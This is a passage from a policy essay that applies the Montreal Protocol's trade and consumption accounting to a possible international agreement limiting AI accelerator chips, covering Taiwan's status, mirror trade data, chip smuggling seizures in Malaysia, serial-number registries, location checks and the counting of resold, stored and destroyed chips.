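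Licensing would also weaken China's reason to join. Under the ozone treaty, members could trade the chemicals with one another. If China joined a chip agreement and accepted a limit, other members would get credit for selling to it, but the US government could still refuse to license the sales. China would give up some of its freedom to build chips without any assurance that it could buy them, so its negotiators would probably want a commitment on licences first.

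### How the ozone treaty treated Taiwan

Taiwan could not join the Montreal Protocol because it was outside the United Nations. Nangle cites the EPA as expecting Taiwan to follow the rules anyway to avoid the trade bans. Taipei Times (2009) quotes a speaker named Yang saying that Taiwan had followed the rules since 1989.

This did not settle whether members could trade with Taiwan. Article 4 bans trade with "any State not party", and governments disagreed about whether that covered Taiwan, which most of them did not recognise as a state. British officials discussed the problem in letters and minutes from 1993. The European Commission regarded Taiwan as a non-party, which would have made it subject to the bans. Britain had told Hong Kong, then its colony, that it could go on trading CFCs with Taiwan. In an early draft of a letter, officials justified this by saying that Taiwan was "not a State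 and therefore outside the scope of the Protocol". The US State Department favoured the same interpretation.

At the parties' meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, British officials looked for a way to apply the treaty to Taiwan without recognising it as a state. They considered a formal decision and an informal understanding. Taiwan then raised the issue in a public statement, which ended any prospect of China's agreement for the foreseeable future, according to the final letter, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The parties could have outvoted China with a two-thirds majority, but according to a Foreign Office minute, *Montreal Protocol: Taiwan*, they probably wouldn't, because they feared that China might withdraw. Britain's environment department called China's participation "the jewel in the crown".

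Britain had commercial reasons for its position, since it wanted to protect Hong Kong's trade and British-owned factories in Taiwan. Hogwood, the official who signed the letter, acknowledged that Britain could tell Taiwan to comply but would find it hard to enforce this. Jill Barrett, a Foreign Office lawyer, wrote in another minute titled *Montreal Protocol: Taiwan* that the interpretation was legitimate but "rather literal" and did not fully fit the treaty's environmental aims. Fletcher, at the trade department, thought world trade law would let governments restrict trade with Taiwan if its CFC policy fell short. They would be acting on their own, though, because the Protocol would not require it.

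Britain then asked the Commission to change its wording. By June 1993, Barrett found that most trade articles in a draft European regulation said "any State not party" instead of "non-Parties". The final version, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3093/94* (1994), defines "State not Party to the Protocol" much as she had suggested. These documents show how Britain, the United States and the Commission understood the treaty, but they don't show that all its parties ever agreed.

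The European Union later dealt with the problem more directly. The *Trade* chapter of its 2000 regulation had a separate article for "a territory not covered by the Protocol". This article applied the same restrictions to such a territory as to a non-party, but let the Commission lift them if the authorities there complied with the Protocol and submitted their data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/590* (2024) still mentions such territories in the title of its article on trade with outsiders.

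Taiwan has written the treaty's rules into its law. It calculates consumption with the treaty's formula, using customs statistics, and bans some imports under a regulation named after the Protocol. It reported this ban to the WTO, where it is a member under the name Chinese Taipei. The WTO's *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* (2020) gives protecting life and health as the reason, and lists no commitment under any other treaty. In February 2025 Taiwan announced new rules on HFCs in response to the 2016 amendment, according to Taiwan Today's *MOENV announces new regulations on HFCs* (2025).

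### What a chip agreement could do about Taiwan

Governments could leave Taiwan's status unclear under the Montreal Protocol because it was one of many CFC producers. But Taiwan packages most of the world's advanced accelerators, so a chip agreement would have to settle its status before anyone started counting chips.

If the agreement treated Taiwan as an ordinary non-party and copied Article 4, members could not buy its chips. Even without an import ban, refusing credit for exports to Taiwan would distort members' accounts. Suppose the United States packages 100 accelerators, sends them to Taiwan to be built into servers and brings the servers back. It adds 100 for production, subtracts nothing for the export and adds 100 for the import. Its calculated consumption is 200, although it has only 100 accelerators.

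Under the British interpretation, Taiwan would be outside the rules altogether. Members could buy chips from it and would count them as imports, so their consumption limits would still work. But the agreement would not cap production in Taiwan, the largest producer, and if China was outside too, no country would count Taiwan's sales to China. The agreement therefore could not limit the world's supply.

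Taiwan therefore needs its own account, with production and consumption figures, limits and inspections. The agreement could define its participants as states and separate customs territories, as the WTO does. China and Taiwan are both WTO members, so China has accepted this wording before, though the Copenhagen dispute suggests that it might not do so again. China might also ask to include Taiwan in China's account. Shipments from Taiwan to the mainland would then count as domestic and drop out of the trade figures, and the United States would almost certainly refuse.

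A version of the EU's rule would be a reasonable fallback. Each member would decide for itself whether Taiwan complied, based on data that Taiwan published and inspectors checked, and would treat it as a participant if it did. This would avoid a vote that China could block. But members might disagree, so one could credit exports to Taiwan while another did not. Taiwan would also have to follow limits that it had no formal say in setting. It would have less reason to do so than it had with CFCs, because buyers need its chips more than they needed its refrigerants.

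### Extra production for developing countries

The ozone treaty gave developing countries an extra ten years to meet its limits. To supply them in the meantime, it let producers in developed countries exceed their production limits by up to 10 percent of their 1986 output, and later by 15 percent, for "basic domestic needs". OECD says this was meant to keep developing countries from building CFC factories. According to the treaty text from Imprensa Oficial, Macau's government printer, the exception continued even after a producer's ordinary limit reached zero. A country that had made 1,000 tonnes in 1986 could still make 150 for developing countries.

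The United States implemented this through another kind of allowance. According to Nangle, producers got "potential production allowances" equal to 10 percent of their baseline, which they could use only after exporting to a party. Arrival did matter here, because the extra production right was valid only in the period when the goods reached the buyer's country. In Europe, national authorities could let a producer exceed its limit for this purpose if they told the Commission in advance.

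The exception had drawbacks. The OECD warned that smugglers could pass off their shipments as this kind of legal trade. In 1997, African countries complained that imports of used refrigerators and other CFC equipment were keeping them dependent on old technology. The parties later based the extra production allowance on what producers had supplied to developing countries in the late 1990s, and ended it for CFCs in 2010.

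The original reason is weaker for chips because few developing countries could build an advanced packaging industry in response to a shortage, although China already has one and India might try. A better reason is that a production cap could make accelerators scarce, and large American companies could then outbid universities and hospitals in Kenya or Bangladesh, even if those countries were far below their own consumption limits.

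An extra 10 percent would be a lot of chips, though. If Taiwan's production limit were 5 million H100 equivalents, the extra 10 percent would allow another 500,000, enough for several very large data centres. Refrigerant sold to a developing country mostly ended up in refrigerators and air conditioners there, but a data centre in a developing country can serve customers anywhere, so the chips might meet no domestic need.

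Choosing who qualifies would also be difficult. Under the ozone treaty, developing countries qualified if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person. China qualified easily because the 46,600 weighted tonnes it used in 1986 came to about 0.04 kilograms per person. A similar test for chips could give extra supply to a populous country with one of the world's largest AI industries and deny it to a small country with one foreign-owned data centre.

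Reserving part of the existing production limit would be safer than adding to it. With a limit of 5 million units, Taiwan could set aside 100,000 for countries with few chips, both in total and per person, and release any that those countries did not order by a fixed date. World supply would stay within 5 million. Buyers would have to show that local institutions would use the chips, and the seller would get its reserved production allowances only after the buyer's country had confirmed delivery.

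## Checking one country's exports against another's imports

Every shipment between two parties should be recorded twice, as an export by one country and as an import by the other. Statisticians call these paired entries mirror data. The consumption formula subtracts exports and adds imports, so when the two entries differ, the world total is wrong, and usually at least one country's figure is too. The Montreal Protocol had been in force for 15 years before anyone compared these entries for all its parties, and they did not match well.

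### The first comparison

In 2004 the Ozone Secretariat added up the imports and exports that parties had reported for 1997 to 2002. According to Brack and colleagues, imports came to 2.22 million tonnes and exports to 2.10 million, a gap of 5.3 percent of imports. When the Secretariat weighted the chemicals by ozone-depleting potential, the gap grew to 12.6 percent. The Secretariat suspected that some importers and exporters had recorded the same shipment as different chemicals.

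CFCs and carbon tetrachloride accounted for most of the gap. Imports exceeded exports by about 55,000 tonnes for CFCs and 57,000 tonnes for carbon tetrachloride, roughly 13 percent of imports in each case. For HCFCs, total imports and exports were within about 1 percent of each other.

The CFC gap also appears in the treaty's main figures, because when recorded imports exceed recorded exports, world consumption exceeds world production by the same amount.

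| Year | CFC imports minus exports (tonnes) | CFC consumption minus production (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 13,923 | 14,143 |
| 1998 | 16,447 | 16,148 |
| 1999 | 3,705 | 2,367 |
| 2000 | 11,346 | 13,572 |
| 2001 | 10,584 | 8,824 |
| 2002 | −970 | −2,265 |

The columns differ slightly, probably because countries later corrected some figures and some of the trade was feedstock, which the consumption figure leaves out.

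The problem had already appeared in 1995, when reported CFC consumption exceeded production by 27,000 ODP-tonnes, about 10 percent of the world total. Countries can't acquire more CFCs in a year than factories make, except by drawing on old stock, which the formula doesn't count as consumption. If demand had exceeded production, prices should have risen, but in this period they fell to their lowest level. The treaty's technical panel asked whether countries were over-reporting consumption or under-reporting production.

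When recorded imports exceed recorded exports, the gap could have either of two causes. If chips were counted as production but their export wasn't recorded, the figure for world consumption is too high. If a factory left a batch out of both its production and its export figures, and the buyer recorded the import, world consumption is right but production is too low.

### Seven pairs of countries

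UNEP also compared individual trading partners in Asia, using customs data from a commercial database.

| Year | Exporter | Importer | Recorded exports of CFCs (tonnes) | Recorded imports of CFCs (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | China | Indonesia | 1,529 | 248 |
| 2003 | China | Malaysia | 1,288 | 414 |
| 2001 | China | Thailand | 308 | 1,653 |
| 2003 | China | Philippines | 622 | 412 |
| 2004 | India | Philippines | 561 | 235 |
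| 2001 | India | Thailand | 3,472 | 877 |
| 2004 | Singapore | Malaysia | 801 | 124 |

UNEP picked these cases because the gaps were large. The gaps were generally smaller in other years, but no pair of countries had matching figures in any year.

In six of the seven cases, the exporter recorded more than the importer, whereas in the world totals recorded imports exceeded recorded exports. Errors in opposite directions must therefore have partly cancelled out in those totals, so the amount of misrecorded trade was larger than the 5 percent gap between them.

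Thailand's two rows show one way this happens. Thailand recorded 1,345 tonnes more from China than China reported exporting, and 2,595 tonnes less from India than India reported. Together, the two suppliers reported exporting 3,780 tonnes to Thailand, while Thailand recorded importing 2,530, a gap of 1,250. Thai customs may have recorded some Indian gas as Chinese, which would distort both comparisons without changing Thailand's consumption.

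### Sorting the causes

Each kind of mistake leaves a different pattern in the records.

| Cause | Gap in the records | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January | Exports exceed imports | The gap reverses the next year |
| The two countries use different codes | One chemical has too many imports and another too few | The gap continues |
| The exporter doesn't record exports | Imports exceed exports | The gap continues |
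| The importer misses a delivery, or someone smuggles it in | Exports exceed imports | The gap continues |
| Neither country records the shipment | None | None |

Timing can't explain much of the CFC gap. Over six years, only goods in transit at the start and end of the period affect the comparison. To produce a gap of 55,000 tonnes, more than seven months' worth of 1997 imports would have had to be at sea on 1 January 1997.

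Wrong customs codes played a part. In 2004 data from one large importing country, Brack and colleagues found several entries for HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, under the code for CFC-12. A tonne of HCFC-22 counts as 0.055 weighted tonnes and a tonne of CFC-12 as 1, so this mistake multiplies the weighted amount by about 18. But if recording HCFC imports as CFCs explained the whole CFC gap, HCFC exports would have exceeded HCFC imports by as much as CFC imports exceeded CFC exports. The HCFC difference was only about 12,500 tonnes, so unless some other error hid the rest, this confusion explains less than a quarter of the CFC gap.

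Missing export records better explain the world totals. A review of nine developing countries in 2005 found that only three licensed exports. Customs services everywhere tend to watch imports more closely than exports because they tax imports.

Smuggling is more plausible when the importer reports less than the exporter. Indonesia had licensed only one company to import CFCs, yet China reported exports to many Indonesian companies. Brack and colleagues put illegal trade in CFCs at 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes a year, or 10 to 20 percent of legal trade. The estimate is rough because it relies on seizures, market surveys and what dealers told undercover investigators. Comparing the two countries' trade records can't improve it much, because the comparison doesn't reveal goods that both countries missed.

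The direction of a gap is also some evidence of motive. A government that wanted to understate its consumption would report too many exports or too few imports, and either would make reported exports exceed reported imports. In the world totals for 1997 to 2002, reported imports were higher, which looks more like neglect than cheating. Under an AI agreement with tight limits, reported exports might be higher instead, and inspectors should be more suspicious of that gap.

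### The repairs the ozone parties made

In 2005 the parties to the Montreal Protocol asked exporting countries, in Decision XVII/16, to name the destination of every export. The Secretariat tells each importing country the total that others report exporting to it. In 2012, in Decision XXIV/12, the parties created a voluntary form on which importing countries can name the source of their imports, and told the Secretariat to pass the totals to any exporting country that asks. They also acknowledged that differences between the export and import figures may come from year-end shipments or incomplete data as well as from illegal trade.

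Countries report the destinations of their exports more fully than the sources of their imports. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they named the destination for 99 percent of their 2024 exports by weight, up from 72 percent in 2012. They named the source for 72 percent of imports, and 71 of the 167 importing countries named none. In April 2026 the Secretariat sent the import data for 2024 to the only 25 countries that had asked for it, and in May it sent the export data to 161 countries. A country using this data to look for a missing shipment from January 2024 would be starting more than two years after the shipment was sent.

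Informal prior consent is meant to catch problems before goods leave the exporting country. An official there asks a counterpart in the importing country, through a secure website, whether the buyer may import the shipment. As of October 2025, 112 countries and the European Union had registered, including China and India but not the United States, according to UNEP OzonAction's *The Informal Prior-Informed Consent*. In 2023 and 2024, officials used it to check about 250,000 tonnes, equal to roughly 19 percent of the exports reported for those years. They rejected 1,895 tonnes, in some cases because the buyer had exceeded its quota, had no licence or presented a false one. Nobody told UNEP the outcome for 42 percent of the tonnage checked.

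Consent systems often fail because nobody replies. In 2005 the parties urged exporters of CFCs to get written confirmation that a developing country needed the chemicals. European companies began asking twice and then shipping even if nobody answered. The US government didn't ask, because an earlier request for written confirmation had brought no response.

Argentina tracked its own permits more reliably. Its licensing system required confirmation of how each permit was used and alerted officials if an import permit was still unused after 30 days. A chip agreement could track every consent in the same way and treat a failure to reply as a refusal, but one slow office could then delay a data centre.

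Many national systems still can't supply the records needed for a good comparison. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) summarises a Secretariat review of 100 licensing systems. Only 70 explicitly require a licence for exports, which is mandatory under the treaty, and only 29 issue a licence for each shipment. About a quarter cover goods in transit. In July 2026 the parties discussed extending licences to transshipments, re-exports and free trade zones, according to Refindustry's *EIA flags illegal refrigerant trade risks ahead of MOP38*.

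The current gaps between pairs of countries are hard to estimate. Under Decision XXIV/12, the Secretariat gives the import-side figures only to the exporter concerned, so outsiders can't repeat UNEP's comparison. The 2023 gap in world HFC totals doesn't help much, since it probably comes mostly from countries missing from the tables.

The mirror tests led to some action. After UNEP's study, China and Indonesia began checking their trade with each other, as did China and Thailand. China cut the number of registered exporters from more than 13 to five and required them to show that each buyer could legally import the goods.

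### Repeating the test for Taiwan's chips

Taiwan is the obvious place to start for accelerators, but the best-known figures for its trade each come from only one side's records. The $6.45 billion of graphics processors that went to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025 is Taiwan's export figure. TrendForce described the April portion in a headline as Malaysian imports, which assumes that Malaysia recorded the same trade, and a mirror test is supposed to check that. The figure of $28.4 billion for Mexico's server imports from Taiwan also comes from only one side. Testing either figure requires the other country's records for the same months and the same codes.

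Even then, some gaps would come from differences in record-keeping rather than missing chips. Exporting countries usually record the value of goods at the port of departure, while many importing countries add freight and insurance. The two customs services may also classify the same goods under different codes or disagree about where they come from. Mexico would record a GB300 rack as an export to the United States. But US customs treats the rack as Taiwanese, so US import statistics, which go by country of origin, may list it under Taiwan.

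It would therefore be safer to add American server imports from Taiwan and Mexico together and compare the sum with the total those two countries report shipping to the United States. As with Thailand's CFCs, combining the suppliers removes the confusion over which one a shipment came from.

A gap in dollars is also difficult to convert into chips. If the graphics processors that went to Malaysia cost $30,000 each, $6.45 billion would buy 215,000 of them. At $50,000 each, it would buy 129,000. If Malaysia's records came out 5 percent lower, the gap at the $30,000 price could mean that 10,750 processors were missing, or that the two customs services valued the same processors differently. Even equal values are weak evidence that the same chips arrived, since a few expensive chips can cost as much as many cheap ones.

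### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Two Malaysian seizures in 2026 show how large this difference can be. On 5 June, officers inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October, they found 30 more in the same zone, worth about 50 million ringgit, or $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The two shipments would look nearly the same in a table of trade values, even though the first had more than twice as many servers. Customs didn't say how many accelerators were in either shipment.

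In both cases, officials said the paperwork misdescribed the goods and that the servers were bound for another Asian country without the permit Malaysia requires. They believe one syndicate was behind both shipments and several other attempts. They have not named the origin or destination country, and the investigation continues.

Seizures show that diversion happens but give little indication of its scale. These two were worth about $25 million in total, less than half a percent of the value of the graphics processors that Taiwan sent to Malaysia in four months of 2025. The servers that inspectors miss could be worth a few times as much as those seized, or many times as much.

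### Malaysia's missing import records and the Megaspeed inquiry

Malaysia has no import licence for AI chips and no complete list of Nvidia's data centre customers in the country, so it asked the United States for importers' names in December 2026. It has 117 approved data centre projects to track, according to The News International.

The request came after the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List on 23 November 2026. They now need a licence to buy American goods and will probably not get one. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company alleged to have diverted Nvidia chips to China, and US authorities have been investigating it since 2024. The company says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to the Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*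 (2026).

The next day, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country's own investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Malaysia's review would also cover chips routed through the country and examine whether any re-exports had been legal, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026). None of this establishes that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

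To keep a consumption account, officials would have needed the same facts from the start. If Malaysia had recorded each chip on arrival and departure, officials could compare the two lists instead of reconstructing the trade from company files. A list of importers would help them decide whom to ask, but they would also need the number of chips, the models and the dates.

The United States may soon hold much of that information. In November it said that shipments of advanced chips to four Southeast Asian countries would need its permission, according to Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* (2026). Licence applications normally name the buyer and the quantity. If the United States shared them, Malaysia could compare them with its own records of arrivals, much as importing countries can do for refrigerants with the Ozone Secretariat's letters. But the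 licences would cover only chips subject to US controls, and permission to ship doesn't prove that anything arrived.

### What inspectors can do with chips that they can't with gas

One kilogram of CFC-12 is identical to any other, so once it has left its cylinder, nobody can tell who made it or which country counted it. But manufacturers give accelerators, boards and servers serial numbers, so an inspector can ask about a particular item.

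AI servers are valuable enough to make checking each one practical. The servers in the October seizure were worth roughly $400,000 each, so a $100 check would cost about 0.025% of a server's value. The same check would cost nearly twice as much as the gas in a standard 13.6-kilogram cylinder, which was worth about $54 at the price Brack and colleagues assumed, $4 a kilogram.

A chip also stays in one piece for years, so inspectors can count it long after it arrives. They don't have to count them all. If a fraction *f* of the chips in a register is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

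1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Random sampling usually catches large diversions but often misses small ones. Suppose a register lists 50,000 accelerators and 1,000 of them, or 2 percent, are missing. A random check of 150 would include at least one of the missing accelerators about 95 percent of the time. If only 100 were missing, the same check would include one about 26 percent of the time.

Scientists can measure CFCs in the atmosphere, which gives an independent check on the world total. In 2018 they detected unexpected emissions of CFC-11 this way. There is no comparable way to measure how many AI accelerators exist.

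The closest substitute is to count the parts. High-bandwidth memory comes from only a few makers, and each accelerator model uses a known number of stacks. A B300 takes eight, so a plant that received 8 million stacks could have packaged at most 1 million B300s. If it reported 800,000, inspectors would ask about the other 1.6 million stacks. Some may be in stock, and others may have failed in packaging or gone into other models. This check would address whether factories were reporting all they made, a question the ozone treaty's technical panel couldn't answer.

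### Registries of serial numbers

Malaysia's registry idea and the chip registries in AI treaty proposals both depend on someone recording which chips went where. The Environmental Investigation Agency wants similar records for refrigerants, with a reference number for each consignment and a central database that links national licensing systems. Such a database would be easier to build for AI chips, because a few manufacturers could supply most of the entries.

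Comparing serial numbers would reveal errors that don't show up in the totals. Suppose country A records sending 1,000 accelerators to country C, and C records receiving 1,000, but only 960 serial numbers appear in both records. Forty of A's chips never reached C, and C received 40 that A never reported sending. The consumption formula would miss this because the totals match, but the registry would list all 80 chips for investigation.

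Serial numbers also deal with most of the causes in the table above. If a chip leaves in December and arrives in January, its serial number links the two records, so nobody would mistake it for a missing chip. If each number identifies the model, the registry can assign the right weight even when two countries use different customs codes. An exporter that forgets to record a sale would find out when the chip appeared on another country's import list.

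But a registry still wouldn't show where a missing chip is. It would also leave out any chip its manufacturer never entered, so it would miss Chinese production unless China supplied its manufacturers' records or let inspectors count chips at the packaging plants. If a technician replaces a faulty board and updates only the server's record, the registry will still list a chip that is no longer there. Countries would have to agree whether to track the chip, the board or the machine, and record each replacement.

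Deciding who can see the registry is harder than designing it. Malaysia has proposed a public registry, but companies won't want competitors to see how many chips they have, and a public list of locations would help thieves. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had a milder version of this problem, and they gave each government only the totals for its own trade. A chip secretariat could hold the full list, compare the numbers and tell the two countries concerned only which entries don't match.

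### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would test whether a chip is still where the registry lists it. The Chip Security Act, a bill that US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location.

One method limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a message. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. In practice it is closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs time to respond.

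For a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur, a reply in under 13 milliseconds would be enough to rule out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least that long. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, since the chip could be nearby on a slow network.

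The method is much less useful for deciding which country's consumption a chip counts toward. Johor, where Malaysia has many of its data centres, is across a narrow strait from Singapore. Signal travel times to the two places differ by a fraction of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays would hide. A chip could move from one country to the other, changing the consumption of both, and still pass the check, so detecting the move would depend on customs records.

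The result also depends on manufacturers protecting the key inside the hardware, because if someone could copy it, a reply would no longer prove which chip had sent it. Older chips may not be able to run the check. A chip also has to be powered and connected to reply, so the check can't distinguish a chip stored in a warehouse from one that has disappeared. Inspectors would have to look for it in person.

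## Counting chips after delivery: storage, resale, destruction and remote use

The consumption formula counts an accelerator once, in the year a country makes or imports it. The figure doesn't change if the owner later stores the chip, sells it or rents it to a customer abroad. The Montreal Protocol didn't need to track most of what happened to chemicals after delivery, because they eventually escaped into the air. But a chip keeps working for years, and its users and location can change during that time.

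### Why a year's supply was enough for chemicals

The propellant in a spray can reached the air within months, while coolant could stay in a refrigerator for 15 years. The delay mattered less than the total released, because a kilogram of CFC-11 can escape only once and does the same damage wherever it escapes. Over enough years, total emissions equal supply minus the amount people destroy.

The Montreal Protocol's parties call the chemicals still inside equipment *banks* and deal with these outside the consumption formula. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/7*, the parties invited governments and funders to find practical ways to destroy the banks and asked the treaty's fund to consider pilot projects. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Appendix II* lists national strategies for banks among the reports that countries file separately from their annual data.

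An H100 that runs for five years does five times as many calculations as one that runs for a year, but each adds one chip to a country's consumption.

A limit on yearly additions therefore does not limit the total number of chips installed. A country that adds 100,000 H100 equivalents a year and scraps none has 500,000 after five years and a million after ten. If its chips last five years, the total levels off at 500,000, but if owners learn to keep them running for seven, it rises to 700,000. Under equal annual limits, a country that begins with 5 million units would also stay far ahead of one that begins with 50,000 for as long as the old chips kept working. The limits on CFCs fell to zero, which stopped the additions, but a chip agreement that allowed some new chips every year would need a separate limit on holdings to cap the total.

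### Chips in storage

The ozone treaty counts stored chemicals as supply. This caused trouble when a country made a chemical in one year for a purpose that the formula would subtract only in a later year. Suppose a factory produces 50 weighted tonnes of an unwanted by-product in December and destroys it in January. The country's production is 50 in the first year and −50 in the second, so a country with a limit of zero would exceed it in the first year.

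In *Decision XVIII/17* in 2006, the parties noted that several countries had explained their excesses as chemicals stored for later destruction, use as feedstock or export to developing countries. The parties asked the UNEP Ozone Secretariat to keep a record of such cases, for information only. By 2010 it had listed 29 cases since 1999, involving 12 parties.

The parties then settled the matter in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/20*. A country must identify the excess when it files its data. The compliance committee takes no further action if the country reports that it has measures to prohibit any other use of the chemical. The decision sets no deadline for using or exporting the stock, and it relies on the country's own report.

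A chip agreement shouldn't extend this excuse to buyers. If a company imports 10,000 accelerators in November for a data centre that has no electricity until June, the accelerators should count in the year they arrive. Every purpose the ozone parties accepted would take the chemical out of the country's supply, but the accelerators will stay in the country, and their owner could install them somewhere else next week.

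The excuse would be useful to a country that makes chips for export. In the earlier invented example, Taiwan packages 5 million chips a year, keeps 100,000 and has a consumption limit of 100,000. If another 300,000 finished chips are waiting to be exported on 31 December of the first year, Taiwan's consumption is 400,000, four times its limit. In later years, the stock affects consumption only if its size changes, so if 300,000 chips are waiting again a year later, consumption is back to 100,000.

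An agreement could excuse the first-year excess if Taiwan listed the chips' serial numbers, barred their sale at home and showed within 90 days that they had left Taiwan. Any chips still there after 90 days would count against Taiwan's limit. Inspectors could check this chip by chip.

Chips stockpiled before the first limit takes effect are harder to deal with. They count against no limit, and if a country imports them in a base year, they also raise its later limits. Hoarding chips is less attractive than hoarding CFCs because unused chips soon fall behind newer ones, but a buyer can install them early and use them instead of storing them.

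The agreement could at least record these stocks by requiring each country to declare, every 31 December, how many chips it has installed and how many it has in storage. The 1961 treaty on narcotic drugs has a similar requirement for drug stocks, which the UK government's *Annex A INCB definitions* describes as quantities held in a country for purposes such as medical use or making other drugs. A declaration would not undo the early purchases, but negotiators could take it into account when setting later limits.

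### Second-hand chips

In 1989, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/12H* included bulk imports and exports of used chemicals in consumption, as with new ones. The Protocol's parties annulled it in 1992. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/24*, countries leave trade in recycled and used chemicals out of their consumption, except in a base-year calculation for developing countries. They still have to report the trade under Article 7, so it appears in the records without counting toward any country's limit.

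Suppose country A imports 10 tonnes of a new refrigerant and later recovers 4 tonnes from old equipment, which it sells to country B. Under the 1989 rule, A's consumption would fall by 4 tonnes in the year of the sale and B's would rise by 4. Under the 1992 rule, the sale changes neither figure. The world total over the whole period is 10 tonnes under both rules, because the gas was counted once when it was new and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/12B* excludes recycled material from production.

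The 1992 rule gives B a reason to buy recycled instead of new gas, which is good for the ozone layer. But the parties also urged countries to adopt export policies that would not swamp developing countries with cheap used chemicals, since this could harm local industries or create unnecessary new uses.

The Protocol doesn't count trade in used substances towards consumption, and the same rule would work badly for AI chips. If country A imports 10,000 chips in 2027 and sells 6,000 of them to country B in 2030, B would have 6,000 working chips but a consumption of zero, while all 10,000 would still count against A. Damage to the ozone layer doesn't depend on which country releases a gas, but an agreement that limits each country's computing power has to track where the chips are.

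B would not have to wait until 2030 either. A trader in a country with a generous limit could buy new accelerators, run them for a week and sell them as used to a country that had reached its limit. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/3* notes that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had not applied terms such as "recovered" and "recycled" consistently. "Used" would be harder to define for chips than those terms were for chemicals, because the factory runs each chip to test it before selling it.

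The fix is to return to the 1989 rule and count every accelerator that crosses a border, new or old, at its full weight. An old H100 does as many calculations per second as a new one, so its age is no reason to discount it. Under this rule, A's consumption in 2030 falls by 6,000 H100 equivalents and B's rises by the same amount. A could then import another 6,000 H100 equivalents, or about 1,583 B300s.

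Some countries would get export credit for chips that never counted against their limits. If country A bought 100,000 accelerators before the agreement began and now sells them to country B, it can replace them with new ones without using any of its limit. That rewards countries that bought early. But refusing the credit would make the countries' combined consumption 100,000 higher than world production, since B still has to count the chips as imports. Negotiators who refused it would have to list these sales separately so that inspectors didn't mistake the difference for a reporting error.

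### Scrapped chips

The ozone treaty gives credit for destruction only if the method is on an approved list. Expert panels recommend additions to the list. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/10*, the parties acknowledged the importance of properly destroying chemicals recovered from old products and equipment. The credit makes sense because a destroyed kilogram will never reach the ozone layer, so allowing the country another kilogram doesn't add to the damage.

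Destroying an old accelerator doesn't undo the calculations it has already done, and crediting its destruction in full would change what the account measures. A country that imports 30,000 units and scraps 20,000 has a consumption of 30,000 without the credit and 10,000 with it. The lower figure is the increase in its installed computing power.

Whether to give credit for scrapped chips depends on the agreement's purpose. To keep installed computing power from growing, negotiators could set the consumption limit at zero and give full credit, so each country could replace what it scrapped but add nothing. To slow purchases of new chips, they would refuse the credit.

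The credit for destroying chips would also make some working chips worth more destroyed than resold. If a consumption allowance sells for $5,000 and a used H100 for $3,000, the owner would earn more by crushing the chip than by selling it to a university.

Proof of destruction would have to be stricter than a photograph of a broken server, because an owner could remove the server's eight accelerators, crush the rest of the machine and still claim credit for destroying them. An inspector would need to start each chip, read the identity stored in its hardware and match it to the registry. The inspector would then watch the plant shred the chip, and would close its registry entry so that nobody could claim credit for it again. If a chip no longer started, inspectors would have to rely on the markings on its package. They would also have to question any owner who reported far more failures than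 the manufacturer expected.

The credit for destroying chips could go to the wrong country if the chips crossed a border first. Suppose A sends 1,000 old accelerators to a shredding plant in B. If both countries count used chips, A subtracts 1,000 for the export, while B adds 1,000 for the import and subtracts 1,000 for the destruction. If A also claimed the destruction, it would get 2,000 units of credit for 1,000 chips. If the agreement instead copied Decision IV/24 and didn't count trade in used chips, B would subtract the destroyed chips without having added them. Its consumption would be −1,000, so it could buy worn-out chips from around the world and destroy them to earn permission to import new ones.

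### Chips rented from abroad

The Montreal Protocol has no rule for remote use, because refrigerant in one country can't cool a room in another. If a chip agreement copied the formula without adding such a rule, a chip would count toward the consumption of the country that hosts it, even if a customer in another country used all its computing power.

This would affect Malaysia most. Teoh reported in November 2026 that people in the industry estimate about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The estimate is rough because Malaysian rules don't require data centres to disclose their end users. It also can't be converted into a number of accelerators, because the capacity is measured in electricity, which ordinary servers use too. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business, but the limit is 49 percent of the services they offer.

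If Malaysia joined a chip agreement, all the accelerators in those data centres would count against its limit, and none would count towards China's consumption.

### The US rule of November 2026

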